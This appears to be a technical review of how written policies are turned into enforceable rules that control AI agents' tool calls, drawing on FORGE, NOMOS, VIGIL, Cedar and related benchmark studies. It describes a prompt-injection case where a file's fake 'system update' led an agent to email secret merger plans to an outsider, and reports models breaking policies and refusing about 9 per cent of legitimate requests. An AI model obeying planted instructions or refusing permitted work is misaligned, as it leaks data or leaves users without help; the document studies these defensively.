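In 1983, Fariba Sadri spent two months translating about 50 pages of the British Nationality Act into rules by hand. Language models can now draft rules much faster. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports that a model translated 714 sentences about access to computer systems in about 20 minutes. Someone still has to find the mistakes in the drafted rules, because a policy engine enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

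A full translation has six steps, although some systems skip a few:

1. Split the written policy into separate requirements.
2. Bind each term to tools, arguments and facts that the engine can test.
3. Have a language model draft the rules.
4. Check the drafts. Programs look for rules that cannot work, and people or models judge whether the rules match the policy's meaning.
5. Correct the drafts and check them again.
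6. Have a person with authority over the policy approve the result.

### Drafting the company's rule

The company's policy is a single requirement, but other sentences contain several. Habib and colleagues obtained 1,148 rules from their 714 sentences. Splitting a sentence can cause errors if it separates a prohibition from its exception. If the software turned the company's sentence into a ban on external transfers and a separate permission for approved ones, the ban would override the permission, and a manager's approval would have no effect.

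Binding connects the policy's words to things the engine can test:

| Words in the policy | What the engine tests | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| "sent to an external URL" | The URL of an `http_request`, the recipients of a `send_email` | The tool call and the company's list of its own accounts |
| "company data" | Labels on files and on anything derived from them | The files' owners and the software that tracks provenance |
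| "human approval" | An approval record that matches the call | The approvals page |

Translation systems often restrict the model to names that exist. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, which translates policies into Cedar, a program lists the permitted names from the tools' definitions before the model starts drafting.

Suppose the company's agent also has a tool called `request_approval`, which submits a proposed transfer to the approvals page. A model might draft these three rules:

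```
// looks for a recipient
Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a, "http_request"), Recipient(a, d), not Inside(d),
           CarriesCompanyData(a), not Approved(a).

// covers every tool
Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a, t), CarriesCompanyData(a), not Approved(a).

// covers web requests
Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a, "http_request"), ExternalSend(a),
           CarriesCompanyData(a), not Approved(a).
```

All three rules have flaws, although they look plausible. The rule that checks for a recipient never fires, because an `http_request` has a URL and no recipient. The rule that covers every tool also blocks `request_approval` once the agent has read company data, so the agent can never get the approval it needs. The rule for web requests is the same as the web developer's, so it works for those requests but does not cover email.

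### Mistakes that a program can find

A parser can reject rules with broken syntax, and a schema check can reject names that don't exist. Habib and colleagues measured the effect of such checks in a system where a model fills in a form and a program compiles the form into rules. The form records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. When a grammar restricted the model's output to valid forms, all 714 outputs compiled. Without the grammar, 32 failed to compile. But the grammar hardly changed accuracy. With it, 44.5 per cent of outputs exactly matched a human annotator's rules, compared with 44.1 per cent without it.

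A solver can also find rules that contradict each other or whose conditions can never all hold. AWS says that AgentCore drafts Cedar rules from a customer's English description, validates them against the schema of the customer's tools, and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are overly permissive, overly restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A solver can prove that a rule permits every request, but it can't determine whether a narrower rule still permits more than the customer intended.

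*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows that much simpler checks catch many mistakes. Its system uses a language model only to draft rules. The model produces several drafts, and the system discards rules that appear in too few of them. An ordinary program then compares the remaining candidates with the tools' definitions. One candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked all tools until the user had logged in, including the two that perform the login. Another required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed the customer's permission to check a flight's status.

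The system was evaluated on the airline and retail policies from τ²-Bench. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for airline and 7 of 53 for retail because of structural defects. Even when a much larger model drafted the rules, 6 of its 91 candidates tested arguments that their tools don't have, so the checks are still necessary with better models.

In the company's case, a check of this kind would reject the rule that looks for a recipient. It would also detect that the rule that applies to every tool blocks `request_approval`, and could exempt that tool. The rule for web requests would pass, because the tools' definitions don't show that the company also meant email.

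Yu and colleagues also replay recorded runs of an unprotected agent to see which calls the new rules would refuse. The software flags a rule if it refuses at least 90 per cent of the calls to a particular tool in runs that completed their task. During development, the replay found a rule that refused 95.9 per cent of such calls to one tool. The highest rate in the two evaluation policies was 83.3 per cent, which was too low to be flagged and came from a tool with only six calls. Yu and colleagues describe the replay as a screening test that doesn't certify the rules.

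Replaying old runs would be less informative for the company's rule. If nobody recorded approvals before the rule existed, it would block every external transfer of company data in those runs, including transfers a manager would have approved. The company would learn how many approval requests to expect, but a high rate of blocked transfers wouldn't mean the rule was wrong.

### Whether a rule matches the text

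*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives mutual entailment as the ideal for a translation, meaning that the text implies the rules and the rules imply the text. For a prohibition, let *T* be the set of steps that the text forbids and *R* the set that the rules deny. The ideal is then

R ⊆ T and T ⊆ R

The first condition means that the rules deny nothing the text allows, and the second means that they deny everything it forbids. If the company's policy also covers email, the rule for web requests meets the first condition but fails the second, because it doesn't deny the emails the policy forbids.

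A solver can compare two sets of rules this way, but it can compare rules with a sentence only after someone has interpreted the sentence to determine *T*.

FORGE's translator uses an off-the-shelf language model to turn a policy into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation carries no formal guarantee. They use two weaker checks, which are coverage (whether each requirement has at least one rule) and faithfulness (whether the text justifies each rule). They add that a failed check may point to an ambiguity in the policy instead of a mistake in the translation.

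The rule for web requests could pass both checks. It would pass the coverage check because the company's sentence has a rule, and the faithfulness check because the sentence justifies stopping unapproved web requests that carry company data. But an agent could still email the customer file to someone outside the company without approval. To detect this, the coverage check would have to test whether the rules handle every case the requirement includes, and someone would have to list those cases.

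Translating a policy into rules can settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing. For example, FORGE's Datalog version of the τ²-Bench airline policy allows the agent to issue a certificate for a delay only after a flight change or cancellation. This is one of two readings that Cao found in the policy. The benchmark's annotator had used the other, and a faithfulness check could accept either.

The same rules also omit, perhaps deliberately, a requirement that the agent make only one tool call at a time. In the airline turns that used tools, the agents made several calls at once 34.5 per cent of the time without FORGE and 34.0 per cent with it. The figures show that an engine has no effect on a requirement that nobody has turned into a rule.

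A translation's score can depend on how the policy is interpreted. Yu and colleagues found that, under a strict reading of the airline policy's clause on customer confirmation, an unprotected agent broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of its calls that changed data. The figure was 36.8 per cent under a more permissive reading. Their compiled rules reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent under the strict reading and achieved a fourteenfold reduction under the permissive one. These rates count only violations of clauses encoded in a reference set, so they exclude violations of any clause that both the reference set and the translation missed.

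### Back-translation

A reviewer can find some errors more easily if the software turns each rule back into English. Habib and colleagues do this with a fixed template, so no model can hide a mistake by rewording the rule. In a separate call, a language model then receives the English version, the original sentence and the two sentences before it, and judges whether the original states that rule. If the model judges that it doesn't, a person reviews the rule. Five simple tests that don't use a model catch other errors, such as a sentence with "must" or "may" for which the translator recorded no duty or permission.

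If the company's translator adopted the sales manager's view that a request counts as approval, the back-translation would end "unless a person has approved the transfer or asked for it". The policy has nothing that corresponds to "or asked for it", and back-translation is good at exposing such additions. For the rule on web requests, it would produce something like "An agent must not make a web request that carries company data to an external address without approval." A judge could reasonably accept that the policy states this.

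Habib and colleagues tested the method on requirements for health records, course registration and conference management. They counted 95.7 per cent of the translations as faithful, which left 31 errors in 714 sentences. The check flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, five errors would remain among the 639 sentences that nobody had reviewed. Habib and colleagues also inserted 650 errors into other rules, and the judge detected 94.6 per cent of them. When the inserted error named a broader resource than the sentence did, the judge detected 90.8 per cent, whereas an older check of the rules' structure detected 9.2 per cent.

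These are good results for a check that needs few resources, but the 95.7 per cent includes translations with minor problems, such as a name that is slightly too general. Only 77.0 per cent had no problems. In access control, such a name can expose data, for example by granting access to all of a patient's appointments when the text mentions only upcoming ones. The researchers graded the translations themselves, with help from a language model. They did not know which system had produced each translation, but they graded each one only once, and another group might have classed some of the minor problems as errors, or the reverse.

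Three of the five missed errors were lost conditions. Human approval is a condition, so losing it would turn a permission to send customer records "once a manager has approved" into a permission to send them at any time. The same loss can happen after a correct translation if the engine can't test the condition. The engine in this study, a reference implementation from NIST, ignores conditions, so the ordinary export turned 98 of 715 permissions into unconditional ones. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out and lists them for other software to check.

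The method also examines each sentence almost in isolation. The judge can use the two preceding sentences, but only to work out whom or what the sentence refers to, so it would miss an exception three pages later or a loophole that arises only from combining sentences.

### Test cases and sign-off

A test case pairs a proposed step with the verdict the policy's owner expects. It can expose an omission that back-translation overlooks, but only if somebody thinks to test for it. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a language model writes examples of compliance and violation. The system derives tests from these examples and regenerates its rules until the tests pass. This helps with programming errors, but if the model treats "URL" as excluding email, it may do so in both the rules and the tests, and the tests will still pass. Zwerdling and colleagues scored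 the result on 61 separate tests written by people.

The company could also use test cases for the final sign-off, since the person who owns the policy may not read Datalog. It could ask the owner for a verdict on each of the three steps where the hypothetical employees' rules disagreed. The answers would identify one of the eight possible rules without the owner having to read any of them. A program can help find such questions. Palumbo and colleagues note that a company can query a Datalog policy before deployment to find out when it would block an action. If the owner sees that the policy would let through an email with the customer file attached, they can object before an agent sends one. An hour on the sign-off is reasonable because the owner's decision applies to every later transfer.

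### Clauses that the translator cannot express

A model asked for a rule may produce one even if the engine has no facts that correspond to the policy's terms. If the company's software records only file paths and addresses, the model might translate "company data" as any file with "customer" in its name. The rule would compile but miss company data in a file called `orders.csv`.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by having the translating model report what it can't express. The system enforces the written requirements that come with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. A program first lists the actions, arguments and values that appear in the agent's run. The model may use only this vocabulary to draft rules, and must mark any clause it can't express that way as unsupported. Other software validates each draft,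 and a solver checks the run against the rules.

If a report lists "company data" as unsupported, the company would need to label its files or require approval for every external transfer. The report is useful only if somebody acts on it, because the monitor can't enforce an unsupported clause.

In tests on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. In one false alarm, the written policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so the rule flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event. Validation couldn't catch this error because every name in the rule existed. Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL without the structured intermediate form that the model normally fills in before writing a rule. Detection fell from 95.8 to 90.3 per cent of violations, because the model more often reduced a requirement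 about the order of steps to a ban on one action.

VIGIL takes its vocabulary from the run it is monitoring, and a language model drafts the rules in about four seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve them. Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled rules for each skill to save time. A better reason for the company to store them is that the policy's owner could then review the rules before an agent used them.

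### The Cedar study

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* compares automatic translation with the checks that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand for MedAgentBench, the benchmark with simulated medical records. According to the paper, the policy has 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues coded 23. Gemini 3 Pro drafted rules in Cedar from the whole policy. A program checked the drafts for errors in form, contradictions and rules without effect, and a smaller model checked their meaning. The paper concludes that the generated rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones.

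The model's rules plausibly cover more of the policy than the programmers' rules, since the model attempted all of it and the programmers attempted only part. But the main evidence is how often the Cedar rules blocked something. The study replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar denied at least one step. The table shows the runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. In the adversarial tasks, the prompts were designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy.

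| Tasks | How the agent reached the records | Runs with an attempted change | Runs blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Original | Typed tools | 84 | 79 |
| Original | Typed tools with hand-coded checks | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Plain web requests | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with hand-coded checks | 32 | 32 |

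Cedar blocked 352 of the 358 such runs, including every one in four of the six groups. This result is weaker than the study suggests, because a single rule forbidding all changes to medical records would have blocked all 358. Blocking a correct prescription counts the same as blocking a dangerous one, so the measure can't distinguish good coverage from rules that block too much.

The counts for individual rules suggest that this problem is serious. One rule requires the agent to restate who the patient is before a change, and another requires the user's confirmation. Each fired 416 times, more than any other rule, which suggests that they denied the same requests. If the recorded runs gave the agent no opportunity to ask for confirmation, these rules would deny every change in them. Those denials might be correct under the written policy, but a live agent, unlike a recorded one, could have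 asked the user and tried again. Alternatively, the translator may have demanded confirmation in a form that no run could satisfy. The block rates are compatible with both explanations.

On the original tasks with typed tools, Cedar blocked 173 of 300 runs, but only 79 of the blocked runs contained an attempted change. The other 94 apparently only read data. These totals seem to contradict the study's claim that runs without an attempted change can't be blocked, and they mean that Cedar may be blocking too many reads as well as too many changes.

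The Cedar rules may also miss some violations that the hand-coded ones catch. For the original tasks with plain web requests, Hong and colleagues found violations of their 23 rules in 39.0 per cent of runs, while Cedar blocked only 30.3 per cent. If both figures refer to the same 300 runs, at least 26 unsafe runs got past the Cedar rules. The block rates depend partly on rules that didn't come from the written policy. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers had another model copy constraints from Hong and colleagues' program code. Of the 29 prohibitions that fired at least once, 14 came from this code.

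Testing the quality of the translation would require people who know the policy to label each attempted step as allowed or forbidden. Researchers could then count the forbidden steps that the rules let through and the allowed steps that they blocked. They would also have to run the agent live, so that it could react to a denial. The study acknowledges that it measured coverage, not the agent's usefulness, and warns that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

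### Rules that put questions to a model

Some requirements are hard to express as rules because they depend on what a text means. A program can still control when the meaning is checked and how the result is used. In Palumbo and colleagues' version of this hybrid approach, a Datalog rule can call a language model with a narrow question.

FORGE checks a personal assistant's answers, some of which also need a vice-president's approval. In one example, Alex's manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting this week. The agent, which has access to Alex's private messages, drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. Before the answer is sent, a rule uses a model to check whether the text explains why Alex is unavailable. It does, so FORGE blocks the answer. The agent then tries again with only its rejected draft and the reason for the denial, and its new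 answer gives only times.

Translation becomes easier because the rule can state the requirement as a question, in almost the same words. The program still guarantees that the model checks every reply against this question and that a "yes" blocks the reply but, as with ActGov, it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong "no" would breach privacy, and that nobody has established how often the model errs under attack.

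How much damage a wrong answer can do depends on its place in the rules. The company could keep its original rule and add a second one, with a question that also covers messages without a label:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Text(a, x), not Approved(a),
           llm_check("Does this text reveal customer information?", x).
```

Here the model can only add denials. If it wrongly answers "no", the message is treated as it would have been without the question, and the original rule still stops anything with a label. If it wrongly answers "yes", someone has to approve a message that didn't need approval.

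The company could instead use a question to grant the exemption for customers who ask about their own orders:

```
Exempt(a) :- Text(a, x),
             llm_check("Does this reply mention only the customer's own orders?", x).
```

If the data rule allows exempt messages, a wrong "yes" from the model releases another customer's data, and an attacker who can influence the reply can try to cause that mistake. The guarantee for labelled data then depends on the model, unless ordinary software also checks whose records the reply uses.

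## What the rules achieve in tests and what they cost

Researchers test whole agent systems to see whether the rules stop forbidden steps and whether the agent can still do its job. Many of the tests concern business rules, such as an airline's, and FORGE's test of secret data leaving an organisation is very small.

### FORGE's exfiltration test

Palumbo and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. In one task, a user asked it to summarise a company's conflicts of interest. The file on that company ended with an instruction, disguised as a system update, to send the top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor" for an audit that the head of information security had supposedly approved. In a second, harmless task, the agent had to email a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague.

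With only a prompt instruction against exfiltration, the agent sent the merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it never did. The agent completed the harmless task every time in every configuration. One FORGE rule set was the toxic-flow policy, and the other followed the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, under which an agent may read only files at or below its own clearance and write only to recipients at or above it. An agent with top-secret clearance read the merger plans and tried nine times to email an outsider, but FORGE blocked every attempt. An agent with the next clearance down couldn't list the top-secret files, so it never found the plans.

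Five trials are too few to estimate a leak rate precisely. If all five leak, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 100 per cent, and if none leak, it could still be as high as 52 per cent. All five attacks also used the same text against one small, old model, and the attack might well have failed against a newer one.

The blocking doesn't depend on such statistics, because FORGE decides from the recipient and what the agent has read, and no wording in the fake update can change that decision. Across the three configurations, the agent tried to email an outsider 17 times, and each denial confirmed that the software worked as designed. Repeating the same attack more times would add little. A harder test would let an attacker look for a route that FORGE doesn't monitor or a file that nobody has labelled.

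### FORGE in customer service

The experiment on τ²-Bench is much larger. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with and without FORGE, for a total of 1,968 runs in each condition. All the agents had the written policy in their prompts, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the policy as well as stating it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

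| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Gemini did not gain, probably because FORGE had little to correct. FORGE blocked Gemini in only two of the 50 airline tasks, compared with 12 for Claude and 19 for GPT-5.2. Gemini's decline on the airline tasks was three runs out of 200 and came entirely from tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing, so it looks like chance.

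The same split helps to explain the average gain. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and in those the success rate rose from 38.6 to 69.7 per cent. In the other 117, it was 84.8 per cent with and without FORGE. In the retail tests, the success rate rose from 74.0 to 82.3 per cent where FORGE blocked something and barely changed elsewhere.

Results for single models are less reliable. On the airline tasks where FORGE never blocked GPT-5.2, the share the model completed in all four runs still rose from 51.6 to 64.5 per cent, an increase that FORGE is very unlikely to have caused.

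An agent can pass a task while breaking the policy, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks.

### Hong and colleagues' three benchmarks

Hong and colleagues added their hand-written checks to the tools in the three benchmarks whose policies they had analysed. The agents again had the full policy in their prompts. In the runs without enforcement, the software recorded violations but let the calls through. The figures below are for typed tools.

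| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, adversarial tasks, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

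Hong and colleagues report no violations in any group with enforcement. However, the same program blocks violations and counts them, so a mistake in a check would affect both the protection and the count. CAR-bench's own policy score is somewhat more independent evidence because a language model judges part of it. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the checks.

The agents completed more tasks in every comparison, but the evidence for a real improvement is mixed. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-Bench, where GPT-5 completed only one more task out of 50. On MedAgentBench, an agent that made plain web requests without checks completed 64 per cent of tasks, which is not significantly worse than the 67 per cent completed with checks. Hong and colleagues conclude that such checks are unlikely to reduce an agent's utility. This is reasonable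 for agents with narrow jobs, although a test with 50 tasks could miss a moderate loss or gain.

Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't take as input. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent had to supply the customer's ID so that a program could compare it with the ticket. In the runs without enforcement, the researchers paused the agent and asked it to repeat its call with the extra argument. If it couldn't, they counted the run as unsafe, which may have raised the violation rates slightly. Having to supply an ID may also have made the protected agents more careful, so the denials may not account for the whole gain.

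### When a denial helps the agent

Without enforcement, an agent that makes a forbidden change usually gets a message that the change succeeded, and it ends the task with the wrong result. A denial prevents the change, and the agent can learn from it what to fix. Hong and colleagues explain the gains this way after reading their recorded runs.

Palumbo and colleagues give an example from Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. A user asked it to add a search function to a small web service. The agent wrote code that would have let a visitor run database commands by typing them into the search box. The code passed its tests, and the agent tried to publish it. FORGE denied the step because no security scan had covered the new code, and named the scan to run. The scan found the flaw, the agent rewrote the code and repeated the scans, and FORGE then let it publish.

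How often agents recover from a denial depends on what they have to do next. On τ²-Bench, agents completed 52 of the 68 airline runs and 108 of the 131 retail runs in which FORGE blocked an action. Many of these denials were for mistakes the agent could correct itself, such as adding a bag that nobody had requested or trying to send a refund to the wrong account.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark with prompt injections, agents under the provenance policy completed only 36 of the 151 harmless runs that included a denial. Under the stricter information-flow policy, they completed 10 of 287. In these runs, a denial often rules out the only action that would finish the task, such as sending a message to an address that appears only in an untrusted document. Under the information-flow policy, the agent would have to remove the untrusted text from its prompt to proceed, which it can't do. A clearer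 explanation of the denial doesn't help in either case.

When the company's rule blocks a transfer, the agent learns that it needs a manager's approval, which it can't give itself. It may still be able to finish the task without that transfer, for example by sending a public brochure instead of a customer list. If the task is to send that list and the manager refuses, the agent should report that it can't do the task.

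### Logical rules, ordinary code and a language model

The experiments on FORGE and the three benchmarks compare enforcement with no enforcement, so they do not show whether a logical language is better than other ways of applying a policy. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) compared three methods on the same facts. The first used answer set programming, a logical language related to Datalog. The second, which they call heuristic, used ordinary program code with risk scores and hand-written conditions. The third gave the facts and the policy to the language model gpt-oss-120b in its prompt.

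Each method first had to decide which of 16 tools an organisation should admit. Eight were harmless, and eight were versions that secretly did damage, such as a document converter that also sent the document's contents to an outsider. Ravindran and Deochake repeated the test with four levels of evidence, so each method made 64 decisions. When the evidence included trial runs of the tools but not their source code, each of the three methods rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. When an analysis of the source code was added, the logical rules and the language model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, while the heuristic code rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones.

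The extra evidence counted against some useful tools, because they too run programs and contact websites. The number of rejections understates this problem, since even where the logical rules rejected no harmless tool, they restricted all eight.

In the second part, each method had to allow or block actions in 20 scenarios. In one kind of scenario, which comes close to the company's policy, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they could carry the records outside the company. All three methods judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that the scenarios are few and that they designed them together with the rules, so the score mainly shows that each version implemented the policy they had in mind.

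The tests that removed parts of the policy were more informative. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the language model got 15 scenarios right from the same facts, blocking four permitted actions and allowing one forbidden one. Without its conditions on combinations of steps, the heuristic code got 16 right, and all four of its errors allowed something unsafe. These results suggest that stating the policy explicitly matters more than the method that applies it. They don't show that logic copes better with an incomplete policy, because the logical rules weren't weakened in the same way.

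The case for logical rules therefore depends on advantages other than accuracy in this test. They always give the same verdict on the same input, an auditor can read them, and they need no model call. In the scenarios, the language model used about 2,700 input tokens and about 590 output tokens per decision.

### Running time and retries

Evaluating the rules takes very little time. With 32 airline agents working at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's software. Airline runs averaged 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, while retail runs took about as long either way. The cost of model calls rose by less than 4 per cent.

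Customer-service conversations are short, however, and FORGE's event graph grows throughout a session, so an agent that works for days may wait longer for each verdict than these measurements indicate. Palumbo and colleagues suggest reusing earlier results to make FORGE work better on long tasks. When a rule queries a language model, the verdict is also delayed until the model answers.

Retries usually add more overhead than the evaluation, since each one requires at least one more model call. In the exfiltration test, the average run took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it. In the drug-safety test, where agents had to get approval after every denial, the cost of model calls rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per run. A tool gave those approvals. If a person has to give them, the wait and the approver's time will probably be the largest overhead.

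### Blocked work and upkeep

The rules' effect on legitimate work varies a great deal. FORGE's hand-written rules improved average results on τ²-Bench, but on AgentDojo the provenance policy lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by about 21 percentage points. Small errors in the rules can also block particular tasks completely.

Palumbo and colleagues found such an error when they had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five separate times. They ran each version five times on each of three tasks that the translator hadn't used. The hand-written rules succeeded in all 15 runs, and the translated versions in 15, 15, 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the rules blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The translated rules could require an accepted reason from every customer, but the airline requires one only when a customer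 relies on travel insurance.

The translator compared each version of the rule with a language model's verdicts on recorded decisions and revised it until the two agreed or someone dismissed the difference as a labelling error. But the records contained only three attempted cancellations, all forbidden, so a rule against every cancellation would also have passed. The company could make the same mistake by testing its rule only on transfers it wants to stop. Its test cases should also include approved transfers and messages without company data.

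Ravindran and Deochake found the solver's running time negligible and regard writing the rules as the main burden. This involves choosing the predicates, writing the conditions, adding exceptions for legitimate work and checking the verdicts, but they don't report how many hours it took. FORGE's airline and retail policies contain several dozen rules each, which gives some idea of the effort needed for an agent with a narrow job.

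Rules need maintenance after deployment because they depend on the names of tools and the format of their results. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a rule based on a wrong assumption about either may never match, without producing an error. If a developer renames the `url` argument of `http_request` to `address`, for example, the software may no longer find the destination and may stop supplying `ExternalSend`. The company's rule would then allow every upload. The company should rerun its test cases whenever a tool changes.

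Hong and colleagues suggest that operators could delete requirements from the prompt if the rules already enforce them, which would make each model call cheaper and might help the agent follow the remaining instructions. The agent would then learn of some requirements only when the rules blocked an action. The researchers kept the full policy in every prompt, so they didn't test whether the saving is worth the extra retries.

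These experiments used simulated customers, patients and files, so none of them measured an organisation's everyday work. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to two products that people use, Copilot Chat and the personal assistant OpenClaw, but they describe individual scenarios and give no rates. A company could measure such rates for its own rule by running a trial in log-only mode.

### Whether stronger models make the rules unnecessary

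Better models break written policies less often. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the number of runs with a violation from 26 to 10 out of 50, although the software couldn't classify another five of GPT-5's runs. If this trend continued, a company might reasonably question maintaining dozens of rules to catch mistakes its agents rarely make.

Newer models still make errors. In its customer-service experiment, which used three models, all newer than GPT-5, FORGE blocked at least one action in 11 per cent of airline runs and 10 per cent of retail runs. Some of the blocks may have come from overly strict rules, but many stopped clear errors, such as changing an order without the customer's confirmation.

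In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in simulated business software. The policies included limits on payments, access only to one's own records and approval by two people. Half of the test requests were designed to make the agent break a policy using a tool it was allowed to use. With the policy in its prompt, the agent made a forbidden tool call in 14.8 per cent of 535 such cases, and in 13.2 per cent of another 152 from kinds of software the researchers had kept out of their training data. It also refused about 9 per cent of legitimate requests.

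These rates can't be compared with GPT-5's 20 per cent to measure progress, because only some of the customers in the airline test wanted something forbidden, whereas Shang and colleagues counted violations only in cases built to produce them. Their results show that a recent model can still be talked into breaking a policy it has been given, and that it sometimes refuses permitted work.

Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to check each call. It let through about 8 per cent of forbidden calls and blocked 6 to 7 per cent of legitimate ones. They intend it for policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that operators can use complete programmed checks directly where they exist. Their test contained only cases that a rule-checking program could also classify, so it covers policies for which symbolic rules are a realistic alternative.

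Relying on stronger models instead of rules makes most sense where a single violation does little harm. An airline might accept a few errors a month over unrequested bags to avoid maintaining a rule about them. The case is much weaker for the customer file. As a rough illustration, if each new generation of models reduced violations by the same factor as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5, GPT-5's 20 per cent violation rate would take four more generations to fall below 1 per cent. Even then, a company running a thousand such workflows a day would have about four violations daily.

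As models improve, the rules cause fewer retries because agents propose fewer forbidden steps. Gemini's results suggest that the rules also do less to increase the number of completed tasks, so a company with a very good agent would keep them mainly to prevent rare but damaging failures.

Even with better models, a company needs a record of approvals that the agent can't write to. A program can then check that record before data leaves the company.
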